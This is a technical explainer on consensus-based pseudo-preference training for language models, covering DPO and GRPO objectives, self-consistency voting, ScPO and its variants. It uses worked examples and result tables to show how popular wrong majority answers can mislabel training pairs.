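# Consensus-based pseudo-preferences for training language models, and how they fail

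## Training on preferences without human labels

Consensus-based training is a way to improve a language model without human judgements of its answers. After first training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually refine it by having people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. These comparisons cost money, and reliable ones become scarcer as the problems get harder. Consensus-based training instead has the model answer each prompt several times and uses the agreement among its answers in place of human judgement. Most work on the method concerns mathematics, where a program can compare final answers.

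Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, give a simple example in which a model calculates a family's restaurant bill. The family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then adds a 20 percent tip. The model produced three solutions. In one, it added the dishes up to $90 and multiplied by 1.2 to get $108. In another, it left out the appetizer and added 20 percent to $80 to get $96. In the last, it calculated an $18 tip and added it to $90, which also gives $108.

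These three solutions can provide a training signal without an answer key. Two of them end in 108, so 108 is the majority answer, with a vote share of two thirds. It becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. A developer can then train the model to prefer a solution ending in 108 over the one ending in 96, or give the three solutions rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The majority is right in this case, but if two of the three solutions had left out the appetizer, the same procedure would have rewarded 96, and the vote count would not have revealed the mistake.

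### The objectives behind DPO and GRPO

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. It is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, so the restaurant question has three rollouts. A *preference pair* consists of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. It is a pseudo-preference pair if the order is set by agreement instead of by a person or a checked answer. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this stage of training, that serves as a baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

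The two main training methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), share a goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it over from earlier work on human feedback:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training prompts $x$ and, in the first term, also over the responses $y$ sampled from the policy. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a numerical score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and reference model coincide and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective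 penalises this divergence.

The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward is accurate, and it discourages the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer. The first purpose assumes that the reward was accurate to begin with. If the reward comes from a wrong majority answer, the penalty only slows the policy's movement towards that answer.

DPO reaches the goal without any explicit reward. The objective has an exact solution,

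$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round, so that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley–Terry model. That standard model of comparisons makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate:

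$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_w=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)},\quad \Delta_l=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is now over a dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For the chosen and rejected responses respectively, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the logarithms of the response's probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ from the objective above scales both logarithms, and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference between the scaled values to a number between 0 and 1.

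At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Each update then raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks against their label. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but when a common mistake has put pairs in the wrong order, it gives the most weight to those that the policy still ranks correctly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data, since it has no separate reward model to smooth out bad labels. The survey also notes that DPO compares whole responses, so one error in a long chain of reasoning penalizes the correct steps too. Similarly, a solution that reaches the majority answer by faulty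 reasoning gets credit for its faulty steps.

GRPO keeps the reward explicit. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced it, aimed to save memory: the usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy just to estimate what reward to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt does that job, and each rollout gets an advantage:

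$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage, positive if the rollout beat the group's average and negative if it fell short. The mean is the ordinary average of the group's rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which puts prompts with widely and narrowly spread rewards on one scale. In the restaurant example the rewards 1, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the two solutions ending in 108 get an advantage of 0.71 each and the solution ending in 96 gets −1.41. The policy then maximises

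$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $t$ indexes those tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the current policy's probability for a token by the probability it had when the model sampled the rollout. $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to within a small distance $\epsilon$ of 1. The minimum selects the more conservative of the two values, which limits the incentive for large policy changes from one batch of rollouts. The other symbols are defined as before.

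*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero when all rollouts earn the same reward and the standard deviation is zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the advantage formula and drops the penalty term. Neither change makes the algorithm depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, but a vote count can be used instead.

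### Self-consistency and its assumption

Voting was first used in this field to choose answers from an already trained model, without updating its weights. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) show the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning, sample many solutions to the new question, and return the most common final answer. This answer is $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$, where $m$ is the number of solutions, $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$, and $\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$ is 1 if $a_i=a$ and 0 otherwise.

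One of their questions concerns a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answered 40 when it always took the most probable next token. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, with different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting among 40 solutions raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The much weaker UL2, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

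The method rests on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes should scatter over many. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) adopt this premise for training in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, reasoning that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom repeat the same answer. Wang and colleagues had some support for it, since the share of agreeing solutions rose with accuracy on GSM8K. But the premise can fail when mistakes have a common cause. In the restaurant bill problem, it is easy to overlook the appetizer, and anyone who does so but otherwise calculates correctly gets 96.

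A larger test gives the premise only modest support. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level multiple-choice questions (GPQA Diamond). Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, when at least 80 percent of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. GPQA is a harsh test of voting because wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four options, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a recent model. But on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's agreement also predicted correctness less well than that of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

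### From choosing answers to training on them

Sampling forty solutions per question takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested training the model on the voted solutions, so that it would need only one attempt per question. Huang and colleagues tried this on PaLM later in 2022. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, kept all those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. With voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent on GSM8K and from 63.4 to 67.9 percent on ANLI-A3, a test of whether one statement follows from another. A single solution from the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as a full vote of the original model, and sometimes more accurate. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the majority answer is not necessarily correct. They relied on the observation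 that, on the GSM8K training questions, wrong majority answers tended to get fewer votes and so contributed fewer bad solutions.

This kind of fine-tuning trains on the winning answers and discards the losing ones. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), which first circulated in 2024, uses both by building DPO pairs from the most-voted and least-voted answers. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewards every rollout that matches the majority answer instead of building pairs. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings these two approaches together, treating rewards and pairs as two uses of the same pseudo-label, and regenerates the DPO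 pairs from the current policy during training.

### Other signals that need no answer key

Agreement is one of several training signals that can replace human labels. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) divide reward signals into those that come from the model's own outputs and probabilities and those that come from outside it. Agreement and confidence both belong to the first group, though they measure different things. Another alternative to voting is to have a model grade its own answers, but their analysis leaves out general-purpose methods of this kind.

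In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B grade four of its own responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then trained it with DPO to prefer the best-graded response to the worst. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 9.94 to 20.44 percent, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Training started from about 3,200 human-written examples, so the method still used some human data. To reject the 96-dollar solution, a judge must notice the missing appetizer, while voting only requires comparing three numbers. Prasad and colleagues preferred voting largely for this reason, citing evidence that models are poor at assessing their own solutions to problems with one right answer.

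Token-level confidence looks inside a single response. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a score called self-certainty as the reward in GRPO:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The score is high when the policy's predictions are sharply peaked at every step, so a solution ending in 96 could score well even if no other solution agreed with it. Weighting votes by confidence may not help much either. When Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes on GSM8K by the length-adjusted probability of each solution, accuracy was 74.1 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for plain counting, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probability.

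An outside checker supplies information that the rollouts do not contain. For the restaurant bill, a calculator would be enough if it were given the right sum. Chen and colleagues let the rollouts vote for a candidate answer, then pass it to Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Rollouts with the majority answer earn the full reward only if Lean verifies the proof. A failed check is harder to interpret, since the answer may be wrong or the system may have failed to formalise the problem or find a proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds a tool to TTRL to catch popular wrong answers before their vote share grows from round to round. These checkers work only on problems that a machine can check, a narrower class than those on which a model can vote.

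### Correct answers or common ones

Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it half the time. Human preference labels are partly meant to teach the model this distinction. If a majority vote among the model's own rollouts replaces those labels, a misconception that appears in most rollouts becomes the pseudo-label. According to Wang and colleagues (2026), no number of rollouts is enough, in general, to detect such a wrong majority without outside supervision.

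Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. He and colleagues argue that rewards drawn from the model itself all end up sharpening the policy, concentrating its probability on answers it already favoured, which helps only if those answers were mostly right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the matter unsettled and examines whether the errors in the votes have a component in common across whole batches of prompts. If they do not, the combined update might still resemble one from checked answers even when many individual votes are wrong. Rising accuracy on a benchmark cannot by itself show whether training on agreement teaches a model correct answers or only common ones, because a policy that merely repeats its favourite answers more reliably will also improve wherever those answers were correct.

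## From vote counts to preference pairs for DPO

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but a vote among rollouts gives only a count for each answer. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), by Prasad and colleagues, turns these counts into pairs. It starts with a model and a set of problems without answers. In each round, the current model answers the problems, a program builds pairs from the votes, and training on those pairs produces the model for the next round.

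### One round of ScPO

For each problem $x$, the current model $M_t$ samples $k$ responses. Prasad and colleagues sampled eight per problem on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to 0.7. A program then extracts the final answer from each response and computes the vote count $V(y)$, the number of sampled responses, including $y$ itself, that have the same final answer as $y$.

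If no answer gets at least $\tau$ votes, ScPO drops the problem. Otherwise a response with the most votes becomes the chosen response $y^+$, and one with the fewest votes becomes the rejected response $y^-$. Several responses usually share the winning answer, and ScPO picks one of them at random, so the one with the soundest reasoning has no advantage. Each pair then gets a weight equal to its vote margin,

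$$w(x)=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The model trains on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}}=-\,w(x)\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+)-\Delta(y^-)]\big)-\frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+|x),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{M_\theta(y|x)}{M_t(y|x)}$$

$M_\theta$ is the model in training, and the reference model is $M_t$, the frozen model that generated the responses. $\Delta(y)$ is the same log ratio as in plain DPO, so the first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight. The second term is a likelihood term that falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ scales the term. Prasad and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1.

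The combination of the two terms comes from IRPO, a supervised method that builds its pairs using gold answers, the checked answers supplied with a dataset. IRPO always chooses a correct response and rejects an incorrect one, and it gives every pair a weight of 1. It is a natural comparison for ScPO because the main difference between them is the source of the labels.

ScPO also uses a language model to write new problems. For the mathematics experiments, Llama-3 Instruct 8B was given four example problems and wrote a similar one, with no requirement to supply an answer. Some of the new problems make no sense, but responses to these tend to give different answers, so the vote threshold removes many of the problems.

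In later rounds, a model that has trained on agreement may give the same answer in all eight samples, which leaves no response to reject. ScPO then draws eight more samples at a higher temperature of 1.2, to make the answers more varied, and looks for a rejected response among them.

Prasad and colleagues built the training pairs without gold answers, but they still used some labels. They held back about 800 problems with known answers from each of the two mathematics datasets, and used accuracy on these problems to set the vote threshold and choose which saved version of the model to keep.

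### Eight rollouts and three possible truths

Suppose eight rollouts for one problem give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. If the threshold is half the votes, the problem stays in the dataset because 12 has five of the eight. A response ending in 12 becomes the chosen response, the response ending in 9 becomes the rejected one, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

At the start of the round, $M_\theta$ and $M_t$ are identical, so the DPO term is 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the two log ratios becomes log 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives 0.69, the logistic function maps that to 2/3, and the DPO term drops to 0.20.

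The DPO term would drop to the same 0.20 if the chosen response became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because it depends only on the ratio of the two changes. The likelihood term discourages this because it rises whenever the chosen response becomes less probable, however far the rejected one has fallen.

None of this arithmetic involves the true answer. The pair, the weight and the update are identical in all three rows of this table:

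| True answer | Correct rollouts | Chosen response (12) | Rejected response (9) | Order of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 of 8 | correct | wrong | right |
| 15 | 2 of 8 | wrong | wrong | neither right nor reversed |
| 9 | 1 of 8 | wrong | correct | reversed |

If the correct answer is 15, then 12 is a popular error, a wrong answer with more votes than the correct one. The pair compares two wrong answers and leaves out the two correct rollouts. Training on it may still do harm, because the likelihood term raises the probability of a solution ending in 12, which lowers the total probability of all other responses. If the correct answer is 9, training directly lowers the probability of the only correct solution in the sample.

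On hard problems, both responses in a preference pair are probably often wrong. *sGPO* (2026) sampled eight answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math to each problem in DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics training problems. It sorted the problems by difficulty twice, once by how much the answers agreed and once by how many were correct. Of the problems classed as trivial by agreement, 92 percent were also trivial by correctness. But the three harder classes by agreement included 5,216 problems with no correct answer among the eight. These made up 21, 44 and 70 percent of the three classes, from easiest to hardest. On these problems, a voting rule that built a pair from the eight answers would choose one wrong answer over another.

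### Results on Llama-3 8B

Prasad and colleagues tested ScPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models from 2024. The scores are low by later standards, but they are used here only to compare training signals. The third test, ZebraLogic, consists of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they like. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single response, which the model generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

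| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17 | 14.46 | 11.6 |
| ScPO, one round | 61.03 | 17.36 | 17.0 |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.91 | 19.72 | 18.1 |
| Imitating majority solutions, two rounds | 56.71 | 16.96 | 16.8 |
| Pairs from gold answers, two rounds | 64.29 | 20.32 | not run |

Two rounds of ScPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 22.7 points, compared with 23.1 for two rounds with gold answers. ScPO also beat fine-tuning on majority solutions alone, the older approach of Huang and colleagues. Gold answers still helped. A mixed version that used gold answers where they existed and votes for the newly written problems reached 66.64 percent on GSM8K.

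Only ZebraLogic's test puzzles were public, so the model trained on puzzles from the same set that was later used to measure its accuracy. It never saw their solutions, but the result shows adaptation to those puzzles more than a general gain in logic. Most of the improvement came on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0 to 58.2 percent, while accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4 to 2.5 percent.

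The gains on mathematics also depended on the starting model. Prasad and colleagues used a base model for mathematics because the instruction-tuned version might already have been trained on the gold answers. *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on four models that had already had further training. Two rounds of ScPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 71.3 to 81.6 percent on GSM8K, but only from 30.8 to 32.2 percent on 500 problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 92.3 percent on GSM8K and rose from 76.4 to 76.8 percent on the MATH problems.

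The Qwen model hardly improved with gold answers either, scoring 92.3 and 77.6 percent after two rounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had already been refined so much that it could learn little more from their training problems. When correct labels bring almost no improvement, matching scores from votes and gold answers are weak evidence that the votes were accurate.

#### The stalled gain from voting

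Users can still take a vote among several responses from a model trained with ScPO, but a second round of training made the vote slightly less accurate. With eight responses, majority-vote accuracy fell from 71.49 percent after one round to 71.11 percent after two on GSM8K, and from 25.70 to 24.58 percent on MATH, while single responses kept improving. Prasad and colleagues explain that training makes the responses agree more, so a vote among them adds less. On this account, ScPO mostly moves the benefit of voting into a single response. A third round improved single-response accuracy by only 0.30 points on GSM8K and 0.04 on MATH.

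Voting accuracy does not always stall. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, it rose between the first and second rounds, from 71.95 to 75.13 percent on GSM8K and from 27.74 to 30.10 percent on MATH. But training on gold answers had a clearer lead under voting than with single responses. On GSM8K, the lead was 4.5 points with eight votes and 1.3 points with one response.

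Giving a model new problems in each round may also help. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, also trained models with DPO on voted answers, after a first round with answers from GPT-4o. Their Llama-3.1 8B model received different problems in each of five rounds and improved every time, going from 55.0 to 57.8 percent on MATH. Their Mathstral 7B model received the same problems each time, peaked at 68.6 percent after two rounds and fell to 68.2 after the third. Because the models differed too, this is only weak evidence that new problems help.

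### Vote thresholds and margin weights

A stricter threshold gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH by training Llama-3 8B for one round at each of four thresholds. They used gold answers only to inspect the pairs. The accuracy gap below is the percentage of chosen responses that were correct minus the percentage of rejected responses that were correct.

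| Threshold (share of votes) | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | MATH accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36 |
| 0.7 | 6 | under 700 | 68 | 14.76 |

The best result came with a threshold of half the votes. A threshold of 0.7 gave the cleanest pairs, but the model ended up barely better than the 14.46 percent it started from. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the pairs, which numbered fewer than 700, were too few and too alike to train a model of this size. A strict threshold also tends to keep the problems that the model already answers reliably, and it has the least to learn from those.

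The accuracy gap limits how many pairs can be reversed. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in reversed order, because pairs of two wrong answers don't affect the gap. The two shares add up to at most 100 percent, so with a gap of 57 points, at most 21.5 percent of pairs are reversed, and with a gap of 18 points, at most 41 percent. The real figures are probably lower, since many pairs on MATH must compare two wrong answers.

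The right threshold also changes as the model does, because a more consistent model meets the same threshold more often, whether or not it has become more accurate. For the second round, Prasad and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. With eight votes per problem, the minimum is now six votes on GSM8K and five on MATH. The example problem, where 12 received five votes, would still pass on MATH but not on GSM8K.

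Pairs from the problems that pass are weighted by their vote margin. A pair with votes of 7 to 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with votes of 4 to 3 gets 0.125, so the narrow win has a sixth of the influence. To test this, Prasad and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with every weight set to 1. After one round, the weighted model scored 2.5 points higher on GSM8K and 1.44 points higher on MATH. After two rounds, its lead had shrunk to 1.29 and 0.98 points. With votes from eight responses, the unweighted model did better on MATH after two rounds, scoring 25.58 percent against 24.58.

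Both devices assume that a larger majority is more trustworthy. They filter out answers on which the model is inconsistent, but a wrong answer with seven votes still passes every threshold in the table and gets more weight than a correct answer with five.

### How well votes order the responses

According to Prasad and colleagues, ScPO comes close to training with gold answers because vote share correlates strongly with accuracy. They measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when more votes always go with higher accuracy and 0 when the two are unrelated. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. The high value on ZebraLogic makes sense because an answer there is a whole table of houses and features, and two wrong tables rarely match in every cell.

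On GSM8K, the correlation rose with the number of responses sampled per problem, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. With only two or four responses, often no answer gets more than one vote. Prasad and colleagues chose eight for the mathematics problems to save computation.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.20 to 0.59 that Ding found for GPT-4.1 models, but the two studies measured different things. Ding tested whether a larger majority is more likely to be right. Prasad and colleagues included both the most-voted and the least-voted response to each problem. An answer that only one rollout in eight reaches is usually wrong, and this alone raises the correlation. Their correlations show how well votes separate chosen from rejected responses, which is what DPO needs, but are less useful for judging whether a given majority answer is likely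 to be correct.

Voting compared well with a reward model, which is a network trained to score responses, usually on human judgements. Prasad and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM to score the same kind of responses, then built pairs from the highest and lowest scores. ArmoRM reversed more pairs than voting did on all three datasets. Voting produced more ties, but ties have zero weight, so they don't affect training. After two rounds, the model trained on ArmoRM's pairs reached 50.11 percent on GSM8K and 18.08 percent on MATH, compared with 63.91 and 19.72 percent for ScPO.

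ArmoRM even had an advantage on those two datasets, because its training had included parts of them. On ZebraLogic, which it had not been trained on, one round of training with its pairs lowered puzzle accuracy slightly, to 11.3 percent. The advantage of voting was less consistent with Llama-3.1 8B. On MATH, the ArmoRM pairs gave better results than ScPO after one round (20.68 percent versus 19.38), but ScPO was ahead after the second (23.20 percent versus 20.74). A stronger reward model might also have done better than ArmoRM.

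### Which response to reject

ScPO rejects the least-voted answer because it is the most likely to be wrong. In the example, it rejects 9, so if 12 is correct, the model gets no direct training against 15, its most common mistake on the problem. Rejecting the runner-up instead would train the model against 15, at a lower weight of (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375, but a runner-up is more likely than the least-voted answer to be correct.

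PC-Dr.DPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, instead treats each rollout that matches the majority as a winner and all the others as losers. If every winner is paired with every loser, the example yields fifteen pairs, ten that reject 15 and five that reject 9. When the correct answer is 9, only a third of these pairs reject it, while ScPO's single pair does. When the correct answer is 15, two thirds of the fifteen pairs reject it, and ScPO's pair does not. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether correct answers that lose the vote tend to come second or last.

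Using the lowest-ranked response as the rejected one may also become less useful as the number of samples grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on general instruction-following, using scores from a reward model. They trained Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B models with DPO on the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses. As they increased the samples per prompt from 5 to 200, performance fluctuated or declined. They got the best results when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average, rather than lowest of all. With 200 samples, this choice raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 by about 3 percentage points, to 48.18 percent.

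The pairs with the greatest contrast gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is presumably so bad that the model learns little from telling it apart from a good one. Votes differ from reward scores, and the least-voted answer among eight rollouts is unlikely to be so extreme. The concern applies more to large samples and to the responses ScPO draws at temperature 1.2, which are likely to contain stranger mistakes than the model normally makes.

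Yang and colleagues paired each wrong response with the correct response most similar to it, rather than seeking a strong contrast. They compared wording first, then the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens the two responses shared. Such pairs differ mainly where the reasoning goes wrong. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached 82.8 percent on GSM8K and 33.2 percent on MATH after two rounds, against 81.6 and 32.2 percent for ScPO. It used gold answers to separate correct from wrong responses, so part of its roughly one-point lead may come from better labels. If votes replaced the gold answers and ranked a wrong response above a correct one, the close match would focus training against the step that was right.

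### Pairs from a debate

Later methods have mostly kept ScPO's outline but changed how the votes are produced. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) has three copies of a model answer a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again. The second set of answers determines the majority. Responses that agree with the majority become the chosen ones, and those that disagree become the rejected ones. During DPO training, the prompt includes the other copies' solutions.

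Samanta and colleagues compared this with DPO on votes from before the debate, a version of ScPO without the margin weight. They used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Debate pairs did better on all four:

| Gain in single-response accuracy (points) | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Phi 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, votes without debate | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| MATH, votes after debate | 16.7 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
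| GSM8K, votes without debate | 15.9 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| GSM8K, votes after debate | 23.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 18.2 |

Some of these gains reflect more responses with a readable answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and many from the untrained models broke off before giving a result. For the Qwen model on GSM8K, the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8 to 0.6 percent after training. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted when they tested the models without the limit, but they had trained the models with it.

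Agreement after a debate also differs from agreement among separate attempts, because copies of the model that have been shown each other's work can all adopt the same persuasive mistake. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify existing biases.

Other successors apply the approach to new kinds of output. *Semantic Voting* (2025) builds DPO pairs for open-ended text by ranking responses by their similarity to one another. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ScPO's weighted loss to train a model that designs workflows for AI agents. The method ranks workflows by how well they perform when run and uses their frequency only to break ties. It is not label-free, because measuring performance requires known answers or tests.

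### Test cases set by agreement

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Jiao and colleagues vote on program outputs instead. For each programming task, a general-purpose model writes about ten inputs, and the model in training writes many candidate programs. They run each program on every input. The most common output for an input becomes the expected output, and the input and expected output together form a test case.

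Suppose the task is to count the words in a sentence, and one input has two spaces between its two words. If most of the programs split the text at every space, they count the empty string between the spaces as a word and return 3. The majority's wrong answer becomes the test's expected output, so a correct program that returns 2 fails.

A correct program can fail some tests and still pass the others, so Jiao and colleagues do not require a perfect score. They form a pair when the chosen program passes at least a set share of the tests and outscores the rejected one by more than a set margin. These two settings serve the same purposes as ScPO's vote threshold and margin weight.

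They trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B on tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and evaluated it there and on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer competition problems. The starting model had already learned from GPT-4o programs that passed the real tests, so the experiment was not free of labels as a whole. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Tests used to build the pairs | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
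|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Real tests | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Voted tests, about ten per task | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Voted tests, no more than the real ones | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Voted tests came out slightly ahead of real ones because there were more of them, even though only 62.7 percent of the voted tests agreed with a known correct program. APPS supplies about five tests per training task, half as many as the vote produced. When Jiao and colleagues cut the voted tests down to the same number (last row), the model did worse than before the training. More tests catch more faulty programs and reduce the effect of any single wrong test. Two more rounds with additional tasks brought the model to 19.1 percent on APPS and 24.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, while the share of valid tests levelled off at about 67 percent.

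*DSTC* (2024) has the model write complete tests, including expected outputs, alongside its programs. It then selects preference pairs with a rule meant to limit the effect of wrong tests and programs, and trains on those pairs with DPO or a related method.

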